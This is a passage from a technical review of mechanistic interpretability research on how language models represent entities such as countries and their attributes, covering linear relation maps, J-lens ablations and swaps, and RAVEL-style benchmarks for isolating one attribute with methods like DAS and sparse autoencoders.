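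This is good evidence that the model represents the entity and the request separately, which makes reuse possible. A request for a language, formed in a prompt about Japan, also works on the representation of France in another prompt, so the model doesn't need a separate computation for France's language from the start. The experiments used short fill-in-the-blank prompts and models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the layer numbers may not apply to other prompts or models.

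The timing also affects which position an experimenter should edit. When Agarwal copied the vector at the entity's own token, the answer changed in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers but only 2–4% in late layers. Copying the vector at the last token changed the answer in about 2% of cases in early layers and 88–97% in late layers. In late layers, editing the vector at "France" would have little effect because the information needed for the answer has already been copied to the last position.

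### A relation as a linear map

What do the layers between "France" and "Paris" compute? Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed a simple approximation. Let s be the vector at the entity's last token in some middle layer, and o the vector at the end of the model from which it predicts the answer. For a given relation r,

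o ≈ W_r s + b_r

The matrix W_r and the constant vector b_r depend on the relation but not on the entity, so one pair covers capitals and another covers currencies.

A toy version shows how two maps get two attributes from one vector. Let France be s = (2, 1) and China s = (1, 2). To keep it short, let each map produce word scores directly:

- The capital map gives "Paris" the first number plus 3 and "Beijing" the second number plus 3. All other words get 0.
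- The currency map gives "euro" the first number plus 3 and "yuan" the second number plus 3. All other words get 0.

For France, the capital map gives "Paris" a score of 5 and "Beijing" a score of 4, while the currency map gives "euro" 5 and "yuan" 4. If an experimenter replaces France's (2, 1) with (1, 2), the top answers become "Beijing" and "yuan". One edit changes both answers because both maps use the same two numbers.

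Hernandez and colleagues computed these maps from Jacobians instead of training them on the answers. For each of eight examples of a relation, they took the Jacobian of o with respect to s. W_r is the average of these Jacobians, and b_r is the average of what remains, o − W_r s. The averaged Jacobians underestimated how much the output changes, so they also multiplied W_r by a constant greater than 1. The J-lens also averages Jacobians, but over general text, so it has one map per layer instead of one per relation.

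"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested whether a linear map could turn a model's representation of an entity into the model's answer about it. The paper covered 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J. For 48% of them, the map's top word matched the model's for most new entities, but it failed badly on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answers for that relation more than 6% of the time, so the model must use a more complicated computation there.

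A map can predict the answer without describing how the model gets it, so the researchers also ran it backwards. To change the answer from o to o′, they changed the entity's vector by

Δs = W_r⁻¹ (o′ − o)

using an approximate inverse. For a set of selected relations, this edit redirected the model about as well as inserting another entity's whole vector. The maps therefore pick out directions in the entity's vector that the model uses.

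The maps can also recover the correct attribute from an entity's vector when a prompt leads the model to output a false one. In one test, each of 11,891 prompts included a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", then began it a third time for the model to complete. The true answer was the model's top prediction only 2% of the time, but applying the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the entity ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

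Whether the map works also depends on the layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, it worked on vectors from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers erase such information to make room for predicting the next word. Another explanation, suggested by Agarwal's results, is that later layers no longer read the entity's token. When the answer came straight after the name, the entity's last token was also the last position, and the map kept improving in later layers, which fits both explanations.

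### Why some relations are more linear than others

The same pattern appears in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for it in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. The map for country capitals agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, while the map for a person's father agreed 7.5% of the time.

They then tried to predict these rates without using the relations. They computed Jacobians on the neutral prompt "France is known for" and the same prompt for other entities, then checked how high the model's answer to each question ranked in the resulting readout. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. They interpret this to mean that a linear map works when enrichment has already made the attribute prominent in the entity's vector.

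The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and scale of each map using the same entities on which they scored it. The map for a person's university did better than the readout predicted, but for 54 of 91 people the model's first answer token was just "University", which a map can produce without identifying where the person studied.

The readout was also uneven for countries. Its top five words included the right capital for 42% of countries, but the right currency for only 3%. One attribute may be much easier to extract than another from the same vector. A swap that easily changes the answer about the capital could then need to be stronger to change the answer about the currency, even though both answers depend on the same representation.

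### Adding up partial evidence

A linear map describes the whole path from the entity to the answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied the individual components along that path, mostly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They found that several components each contribute to the right answer in different ways, and that these contributions are added together.

Their measurement relies on the residual stream being a sum. If a head writes the vector a at the last position, then, apart from the final rescaling, it changes the score of "Paris" directly by w_Paris · a. The head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so the researchers could divide its contribution into a part from the entity's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They sorted the heads by the ratio between these parts:

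- Subject heads get more than ten times as much from the entity's tokens ("subject" is their word for the entity). They raise the scores of the entity's attributes, including irrelevant ones.
- Relation heads get more than ten times as much from the relation's tokens. They raise many possible answers of the right kind, such as capitals in general.
- Mixed heads draw on both.

MLP blocks at the last position also raised the scores of many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one. The table uses invented scores to show how "Paris" can get the highest combined score even though neither source of evidence ranks it first.

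| Contribution | Paris | French | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "France" | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| From "capital" | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 |

"French" scores highest among the things associated with France, and "London" among capitals. Only "Paris" gets support from both.

Subject heads often raise the scores of attributes that the prompt doesn't ask about. In a prompt about the country Michael Jordan comes from, one of them still raised the score of "basketball". Activation patching on the most important relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that their output hardly depends on the entity. It may depend on the entity more in larger models, according to the paper's preliminary results. The dataset was small and hand-written, and the model counted as correct if the answer was among its top ten tokens.

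### Whether the two accounts conflict

The accounts look different but have almost the same form. If recall were purely additive, the output would be

o = W s + b_r

Here W is the same for every relation, so the entity contributes the same amount to every question, and the relation contributes b_r. Hernandez and colleagues' equation differs only in that its matrix can change with the relation. Either equation works for the toy France questions. A single map that always gave "Paris" and "euro" the first number, and "Beijing" and "yuan" the second, would produce the right answers because the relation adds 3 either to both capitals or to both currencies.

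Adding separate contributions from the entity and the relation fails when an entity has two attributes of the same kind. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris. Suppose her name contributes 5 to "Paris" and 4 to "Warsaw" in every prompt, and any question about a city adds 3 to both. The model would answer "Paris" whether asked where she was born or where she worked. The relation could favour one city over the other, but it would do so for everyone. For the model to answer both questions correctly, the entity's contribution must depend on the relation.

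Attention offers a way to get this. If the attention weights are fixed, a head applies a fixed matrix M to the vector it reads. The relation can change how strongly each head attends to the entity. Ignoring rescaling and later MLP blocks, the combined map is then

W_r = a₁(r) M₁ + a₂(r) M₂ + …

where a₁(r) is the first head's attention to the entity in a question about r. Let one head contribute 4 to "Warsaw" at full attention and another 5 to "Paris". If the birthplace question gives them attention of 0.9 and 0.3, "Warsaw" gets 3.6 and "Paris" 1.5. If the workplace question reverses the weights, they get 1.2 and 4.5. Chughtai and colleagues note that the attention of subject heads does sometimes depend on the relation, and they describe heads as linear maps that occur naturally in the model. The additive account can therefore explain where the linear maps come from, provided that attention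 varies with the question.

Chen and colleagues added neutral changes to pairs of questions, and these changes helped move each question towards its own kind of answer. This is separate evidence against pure addition. However, the swap experiments did not rule out the objection about overlapping words, so part of a country swap's success may still be additive.

Neither account explains the relations for which linear maps fail. For these, an MLP block may combine the entity and the relation nonlinearly. Rohweder and colleagues describe a 2026 study of a one-layer network that worked this way. Each entity's vector was a sum of its attributes, and a small MLP selected among them according to the relation. It is unknown whether large models do the same to find a company's chief executive or a person's father.

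### Directions that MLP blocks amplify

These studies start from particular facts and look for the components involved. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the weights and asks whether the model is built to read J-lens vectors more widely than other directions. For a direction v of length 1 at layer ℓ, Anthropic's researchers define the MLP gain as

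gain(v) = ‖MLP_ℓ₊₁(v)‖ / median ‖MLP_ℓ₊₁(u)‖

where u ranges over random directions of length 1. If the next MLP block turns a typical random direction into an output of length 0.2 and the France direction into one of length 2, the France direction has a gain of 10.

Across 2,000 J-lens vectors per layer, the median gain was near 1 in the first third of the model, rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For comparison, the directions written by individual neurons in the preceding MLP block had a gain near 1 throughout. Among sparse autoencoder features, those most closely aligned with a few J-lens vectors had the highest gain. In the early middle layers, their gain exceeded that of the J-lens vectors, which suggests that the lens only approximates the directions the model amplifies most.

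Gain measures the size of a response, not how many neurons respond. One neuron that writes an output of length 2 gives the same gain as four neurons that each write an output of length 1 in perpendicular directions. The researchers therefore compared each neuron's input weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in adjacent layers. By chance, the closest match would be a J-lens vector for 50% of neurons. It was for about 15% before the middle layers and 60–65% in the middle layers. This is better evidence than gain alone that many neurons read J-lens vectors, though a close match in the weights doesn't show that a neuron responds in a real prompt.

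High gain may also result partly from how the lens works. The average effects that define J-lens vectors pass through the MLP blocks, so directions that those blocks amplify tend to have large effects and get more weight from the lens. The comparison with sparse autoencoder features doesn't remove this problem, because the researchers used the lens to rank the features.

### Heads that relay lens vectors

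Attention must also carry the representation of France to the position of "is". Anthropic's researchers looked for attention heads that pass J-lens vectors along unchanged. They scored each head on two properties of the matrix it applies to its input. The first was gain, again measured relative to random directions. The second was label preservation, which is high if the output for each J-lens vector resembles that vector more than any other. A head that turned the France vector into a large China vector would have high gain but poor label preservation.

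"Broadcast heads" are the top 1% of middle-layer heads on the two measures combined. They scored clearly higher on J-lens vectors than the best heads for any comparison set scored on that set's own vectors. One comparison set was a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which changed their directions but kept the angles between them. The result therefore depends on the vectors' directions as well as the angles between them.

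The researchers then set the output of the broadcast heads to zero on ordinary text and compared the effect with removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that remained, at the most affected middle layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most probable next token changed | 5% | 2% |

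Removing the broadcast heads changed the contents of the lens much more than it changed the text the model would write. These heads matter more when a task depends on a concept from earlier in the prompt. In one experiment, researchers inserted a concept into the user's message and asked the model what it detected. Removing the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not reduce it.

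These heads suggest a different route to "Paris" from the one Geva and colleagues described. In their account, attention extracts the attribute from the entity's vector, so "is" receives a representation of Paris. A broadcast head would instead deliver a representation of France, which later blocks at "is" would have to turn into Paris. A model could use both routes, and Anthropic's ablation doesn't show which one Claude uses for questions about capitals.

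### From wide reading to a particular answer

The gain measure also can't show whether later layers use the France vector to find the capital or the currency. The researchers feed each direction into the MLP block on its own, and acknowledge that other information in a real activation might change the response. Even if the France vector had a gain of 10 in every prompt, the model might use the amplified output to recognise a topic or choose a language instead. The paper also lists one-step factual recall among the tasks the model can still do without the J-space, so the model might name France's capital by another route while its MLP blocks still amplify the France vector.

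The closest match to a common reader of country facts is a subject head in layer 17 of Pythia-2.8b. Chughtai and colleagues found that this head raises the scores of several related attributes of a country, including its currency and its cities, so one component reads an entity's vector and contributes to the answers to different questions. They measured only what the head adds directly to the word scores, and other heads contribute to the same answers. Showing that questions about capitals and currencies both depend on this head would require the blocking test for common readers.

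## Finding tasks that do not depend on the shared representation

Even if many components respond to the vector for France, some tasks may not depend on it. To find such tasks, researchers give the model one text and several tasks that all require the same fact about it, then make the same edit to the representation in each task. If the edit changes one answer but not another, the model probably gets the fact in different ways for those tasks.

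### The language of a passage

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind with eight short passages of prose. The language of each passage was obvious, but the text never named it. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. Anthropic's researchers then swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with that of another language at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

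| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language switches (one sentence is in French) | Yes | Yes |

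Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the continuations and the judgements about a switch mostly stayed the same. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often for every task, so seeing "Spanish" in the lens did not show whether the model was using it.

The researchers edited only the question's tokens, so the model could still get information about the original language, Spanish, by attending to the passage. This was true in every task, yet the model answered "French" when asked to name the language. Naming the language therefore depended on the representation at the question's tokens, while continuing the passage did not. The continuation might have changed if the researchers had also edited the passage's tokens.

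The result for spotting a foreign sentence is harder to interpret. To notice a switch, the model needs to detect a difference between two languages. A swap that turns Spanish into French also turns French into Spanish, so the difference may remain if the question's tokens carry information about both languages. With only eight passages, even a perfect score would also be compatible with a true success rate of just under 70%.

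### The length of a line

In the language experiment, the relevant word was in the J-space for every task. A second experiment used information that enters the J-space only for some tasks. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of the number of characters to know where to break the line. Anthropic's researchers used eleven such passages and compared continuing the text with two questions. One asked for the number of characters in a line, and the other for the first letter of that number. The swap, mentioned earlier, moved counts in the forties to the sixties. In one passage:

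| Task | Positions where the lens showed numbers | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Line break in about the right place | No change |
| Give the number of characters | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | More than 20 | F | S |

The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every passage. Numbers almost never appeared in the lens during continuation and appeared most often for the first-letter question, even though its answer contains no number. The count therefore seems to enter the J-space when the model has to report it or compute something from it.

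The same happened with dialect, which is closer to the country examples. When the model continued a passage written in British spelling, it used "colour", but the dialect's name appeared in the lens at few or no positions. When the model had to name the dialect, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage.

The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than the unchanged Spanish continuation. The J-space held no counts, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange and could hardly have moved the line break. The better evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no numbers, so it must have kept the count in some other form.

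### Naming France and avoiding France

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether a task needs the J-lens vector for a concept, by removing that vector when a sentence implied the concept but didn't name it. One sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name the country described in one condition and a different country in the other. The researchers used 63 items, covering France and other concepts, on which the unedited model did both tasks well.

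Removing the vector in late layers (75–92 on the scale from 0 to 100) made the model less likely to produce the implied concept in both conditions, as expected, since late J-lens vectors largely represent the word the model is about to write. Removing it in earlier layers (38–54) left naming largely intact but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. An equally large edit to another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

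The model therefore needs the earlier representation of France to avoid saying "France", but it can name France without that representation. In that case, something else carries the information to the later layers. The experiment also shows that we have to specify the layers when we say whether a task needs a representation.

### Removing the strongest lens directions

In the broadest test, which targets no particular concept, Anthropic's researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position in every layer of a chosen band, and removed the activation's component along each of them. They kept the vectors for any tokens that were among the ten most probable next tokens in an unedited run, since removing those might have stopped the model from writing its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation differ in the range of layers they cover. The researchers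 place the meaningful contents of the J-space between about layers 38 and 92.

The heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It changed next-token predictions in ordinary text much less at most positions. Where those predictions did change, the correct token often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

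The researchers then tested fourteen tasks:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) |
| Performance well below that of the smaller, unedited Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia questions (TriviaQA), translation, summarising, completing analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
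| Much larger when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its steps | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested in both formats |

Small errors accumulating from one token to the next can't be the main explanation for the losses, although many of the tasks that suffered require long answers. Performance collapsed on two-hop questions, which need only a short answer, and held up better on mathematics with written steps, which needs a long one. The researchers suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. They report a control with random directions for the two-hop questions and ordinary text but not for the full set of tasks, so general damage may account for part of the loss on tasks such as writing sonnets.

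The contrast between MMLU and TriviaQA matters most for questions about countries. Both test factual knowledge, but MMLU includes the right answer among the options, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce it. The ablation seems to affect retrieving an answer more than recognising one.

### Why a swap can succeed when an ablation changes nothing

These results seem to conflict with the country swaps. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic writes that once "France" is in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent, but also lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. The full paper also classifies one-step factual recall as automatic, although swapping France for China redirected the model's answers to most one-step questions about countries.

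Both statements can be true, because a swap tests whether a representation is sufficient to control an answer, and an ablation tests whether it is necessary. The representation is sufficient if changing it alone changes the answer, and necessary if the model can no longer give the answer without it.

Suppose two routes contribute to the answer to "The capital of France is". The first depends on the name in the prompt and adds 4 to the score for "Paris". The second depends on the J-lens vector and adds 6 to the score for the capital of whichever country the vector represents.

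| State of the J-lens vector | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Beijing" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4 + 6 = 10 | 0 | Paris |
| Swapped for China | 4 | 6 | Beijing |
| Removed | 4 | 0 | Paris |

Changing the vector is enough to change the answer, but the model can also answer without it. The unedited model still uses the vector, since it provides more than half of the score for "Paris". In a two-hop question that never names France, the first route would contribute nothing, so the model could not answer without the vector.

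### What else could explain the surviving answers

The first route in this example is a backup outside the J-space. This is plausible when the text names the country, because a model can start adding facts to the vector at "France" before the layers where the J-lens gives clear readings. Anthropic's researchers also found that a model can represent one property in two forms. In one experiment, they showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. Across four such experiments, the instruction typically raised the J-lens reading for the imagined property by several standard deviations. It moved a probe for the same property, with the probe's J-space part removed, by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six.

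For unstated entities, however, a backup seems to do little, as the earlier swaps outside the J-space showed.

Another possibility is that the swap and the ablation tested different tasks. The swaps used short completions such as "The capital of France is", and none of the fourteen ablation tasks used these. The two most similar tasks, MMLU and TriviaQA, gave opposite results. The evidence that one-step recall can work without the J-space is therefore weaker than the label "automatic" suggests.

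The ablation may also have left part of the representation in place. It removed ten vectors at each position, but about 25 are typically active in the middle layers. It also didn't remove the vectors for likely answers, so the vector for "Paris" could remain at the last position even if the one for "France" was gone. In a commentary published alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors argue that if the model has a shared workspace, the J-space is unlikely to match it exactly, because the J-space is built from the model's vocabulary. The ablation could therefore miss a representation of France that corresponds to no single token.

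An experiment on the original country completions could separate these explanations:

1. Apply the ablation to "The capital of France is" and the other completions from the swap experiment. If the model now fails, the apparent conflict came from comparing different tasks.
2. If it still answers correctly, extend the ablation to every active J-lens vector related to France except those for the answers. If the model fails only now, and equally large random ablations do no harm, the first ablation was incomplete.
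3. If it still succeeds, keep those vectors removed and swap the remainder of France's averaged vector for China's. If the answers change to China's, the model has a usable copy of the country outside the J-space.

If the third edit had no effect, the model might have retrieved the capital before the edited layers, or it might have a separate route from the wording to the answer. Repeating the steps with prompts that describe France without naming it would show whether that route depends on the name. The paper reports the swap on the country completions, but not the ablation.

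### Current and earlier entities

How far a model reuses a representation can also depend on where the entity appears in a text. In *Slot Machines* (2026), Bogdan and Lindsey used contexts that describe several entities in turn, such as people with different traits. They found that the model represents each entity at the entity's own tokens in one format, which they call the current-entity slot. The model also copies this information to the next entity's tokens in another format, the prior-entity slot. The two slots use nearly perpendicular directions.

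A linear probe could recover the answers to factual questions from either slot. But the model used only the current-entity slot to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?" or to name the tall person, and attention heads read that slot at the original entity's tokens. The model used both slots to work out who came after Alice or to notice that two neighbouring entities had conflicting traits.

If countries behave in the same way, a model that reads about France and then Japan would hold a copy of information about France at the tokens for Japan. Editing that copy might change the model's answer about the order of the countries but not its answers about France's traits. An experimenter who tested only the copy could conclude that the model has no shared representation of France, even though several kinds of factual question might depend on the original at the tokens for France.

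Bogdan and Lindsey's division of tasks differs from the division between flexible and automatic tasks. "Who came after Alice?" and "Who is tall?" are equally explicit questions, but they depend on different information.

### Whether "automatic" explains the results

The distinction comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, practised operations can run in specialised circuits, while flexible thought relies on widely shared information. The paper and its commentators also discuss what the J-space might imply about consciousness. The experiments here show which outputs change after an edit, and those results do not depend on any conclusion about consciousness.

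A more serious problem is circularity. The paper suggests that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic" in a language model, but then automatic tasks would survive the ablation by definition. The distinction can explain the results only if researchers can classify a task before they test it.

Anthropic's researchers began the language experiment with a prediction about which kinds of task would need the J-space. But they acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the distinction was clear, and that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. Their best criterion is that a model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever process the context calls for.

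The criterion doesn't clearly sort the fourteen tasks. Finding the odd one out and completing an analogy both require comparing concepts, but performance held up only on the first. Translation might well count as a practised skill for a language model, yet performance on it dropped.

Even steps within one calculation can differ in whether they depend on the shared representation. When Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on its answer. Swapping the intermediate result, 21, for 63 made 133 much more probable, which is the answer to 63 × 2 + 7. The first addition therefore seems to take place outside the J-space, while the multiplication reads the result of that addition from inside it. Knowing that the first step was addition would not have been enough to predict this.

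Researchers can avoid the circularity by varying a measurable property of a task. Dehaene and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment in which the first word of a sequence determined the last, so that a sequence beginning with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Removing the J-space contents impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. Researchers know the length of the gap before they run the ablation, so they can use it to predict which new cases will fail.

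## Changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others

Replacing a model's representation of France with its representation of China can change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent together, but this doesn't show how the model stores those attributes. The vector for France might have separable parts, so that later layers get the capital from one direction and the language from another. Or it might only identify the country, so that later layers use the same few numbers to look up every attribute. An entity swap gives the same answers in either case because it replaces the whole representation.

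To tell these possibilities apart, researchers try to change one attribute and keep the rest. Success would also mean that tasks can share a representation in a more limited sense. If a country's capital and language depend on different directions, questions about them use different features of the same vector. The model might still have derived both directions from a single representation of the country in an earlier layer.

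### Cause and isolate

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a model on two prompts and replace part of its internal state on the first with the same part from the second. Wang and Xu did this between questions, but they replaced whole activations. To change only one attribute, researchers need to find a smaller part to replace.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, introduced a benchmark that compares methods for finding such parts. It covers five types of entity:

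| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, language, continent, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

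Countries appear only as attributes of cities and people, so the results bear on France indirectly.

Suppose a method proposes a feature for a city's continent. The researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and set the feature to the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same edit to "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The benchmark turns these two demands into scores:

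- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the second entity's value.
- Isolate is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays the same.
- Disentangle is the average of the two.

Here are some possible results:

| Edit | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole entity | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Change nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
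| Swap part of the activation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The partial swap changes the target attribute less effectively than the full swap, but it is the only one of the three edits that separates the target from the other attributes at all. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5 on facts the model knows, so a score of 0.6 is only 0.1 better than no edit.

Huang and colleagues generally used only facts that the model recalled correctly. They also tested each method on either entities or prompt wordings not used in its training, so a method could not succeed by memorising examples such as Paris and Tokyo.

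### Learning which part to swap

The simplest approach is to change individual neurons, which are single numbers in the activation. This is unlikely to work if the model spreads each attribute over many neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for new axes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed coordinate system. It treats many cases of neuron patching as the special case where the coordinates are unchanged.

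For an activation of two numbers, let the country lie along r = (0.6, 0.8) and the language along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). If Paris has 2 units of its country direction and 1 of its language direction, its activation is

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2)

Let Tokyo have −1 and −2 units, which gives (1, −2). Swapping either neuron alone would change both attributes. To change only the country, the researchers replace the component along r:

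h_new = h_Paris + r (r · (h_Tokyo − h_Paris))

Subtracting Paris's activation from Tokyo's gives (0.6, −4.2), whose dot product with r is −3. The edit adds −3 × (0.6, 0.8) to Paris's activation, which gives (−1.4, −0.2). The result has Tokyo's −1 unit of country and Paris's 1 unit of language.

In practice nobody knows r, so DAS learns it. It starts with random perpendicular directions and repeatedly makes the swap on pairs of prompts. After each swap, it adjusts the directions to make the second entity's answer more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. For most attributes, the result is a subspace spanned by several directions.

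Ordinary DAS trains only for cause. If changing the language as well helps it to change the country, nothing in the training discourages that. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty when answers about other attributes change:

loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes

Three of the other methods in the comparison choose directions without training on the results of swaps. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a dictionary of features. For both, a linear classifier selects the components or features that predict the attribute. An adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal leaves a classifier unable to recover the attribute. A fourth method, masking, does train on the results of swaps, but it selects existing neurons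 and cannot rotate the axes.

### The first results

Huang and colleagues tested all the methods on Llama2-7B at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives disentangle scores for the best layer, as percentages.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
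| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By the definitions above, leaving the model unchanged would score about 50. PCA and the SAE scored no higher than that, while multi-task DAS scored 10 to 16 points higher. An ideal entity swap would score 50, but the whole-activation swap scored less, which implies that some of its answers were right for neither entity.

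The SAE was also at a disadvantage because it reconstructs activations only approximately, and the error can change the model's answers before anyone edits a feature. The other methods don't have this problem.

Some attributes of a city were much easier to separate than others. With ordinary DAS, changing the subspace for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS removed most such side effects and separated language from continent, but it could not isolate country from language or latitude from longitude. These two pairs were difficult for all five methods that trained on attribute labels or swap results.

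Separation also improved with depth. For a city's country, multi-task DAS had a fairly high cause score from layer 8 onward, but its isolate score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. This fits the idea that a model first identifies the city and then adds its attributes in more separate directions. However, a better method might have found separate directions in earlier layers, so the attributes may not start out inseparable.

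### Newer models and methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader interpretability benchmark, repeated the test for three attributes of cities. The answer should change in half of the trials and stay the same in the other half, so an unedited model would again get at least 50%. The table shows the percentage correct at the best layer, with Gemma-2 2B before the slash and Llama-3.1 8B after it.

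| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 |
| Neuron mask | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| PCA with a mask | 70 / 74 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 |
| SAE with a mask | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 |

DAS performed best throughout. SAE features were generally no better than ordinary neurons, even though the researchers now selected the features using the results of swaps. Continent looks by far the easiest attribute to separate, but part of its lead may come from pairs of cities on the same continent, where any edit that doesn't change the answer counts as correct. For country, the best method scored only 14 to 17 percentage points higher than an unedited model, which scored 50%.

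In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second transformer to edit attributes in Llama3-8B. It receives a description such as "the country of a city", chooses which tokens to edit and constructs a subspace for them. Training one such network for each entity type gave an average disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. For cities, the cause score, which measures how often an edit changes the target attribute, rose from 55.8 to 70.8, and the isolate score, which measures how often the other attributes stay the same, rose from 77.9 to 93.9. For Nobel laureates and occupations, the edits usually left the other attributes intact, but the cause scores were only 55.4 and 50.4, slightly below those of multi-task DAS.

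SAE scores have also risen since 2024. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, trains a mask that moves selected features from one city to another. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. One SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.717 on this test in Gemma-2-2B, the average of 0.698 for changing the target attribute (cause) and 0.736 for preserving the others (isolate). The original RAVEL study chose SAE features by how well they predicted an attribute, so part of the rise probably comes from choosing them by their effects instead.

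Even so, the masks do not find one feature per attribute. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a search for the smallest sufficient set selected 12,900 features from one type of SAE and 2,828 from another. *C²R* (2026) used a new training penalty to reduce how much an SAE splits one concept over several features, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same, so reducing such splitting does not seem to be enough. Most of these SAE results may be specific to one model, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that SAEBench's default RAVEL data work only with Gemma-2-2B.

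### Whether the method creates the separation

A method that trains on the results of its own edits might find a way to produce separate answers that the unedited model never uses. An unused pathway of the kind described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* could have this effect. Let an activation contain three numbers:

- The first differs between Paris (1) and Tokyo (−1), but no later layer reads it.
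- The second affects only questions about language, but it is 0 for every city.
- The third differs between Paris (1) and Tokyo (−1), and questions about both country and language depend on it.

Suppose the lead of "France" over "Japan" is 2 times the third number, and the lead of "French" over "Japanese" is 2 times the third number plus 6 times the second. In the unedited model, both answers come from the third number alone, so the attributes can't be separated. A method then learns the direction u = (0.71, 0.71, 0) and swaps the component along it.

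| State | Activation | Lead of "France" | Lead of "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, unedited | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Everything from Tokyo | (−1, 0, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| Only the part along u from Tokyo | (0, −1, 1) | 2 | −4 |
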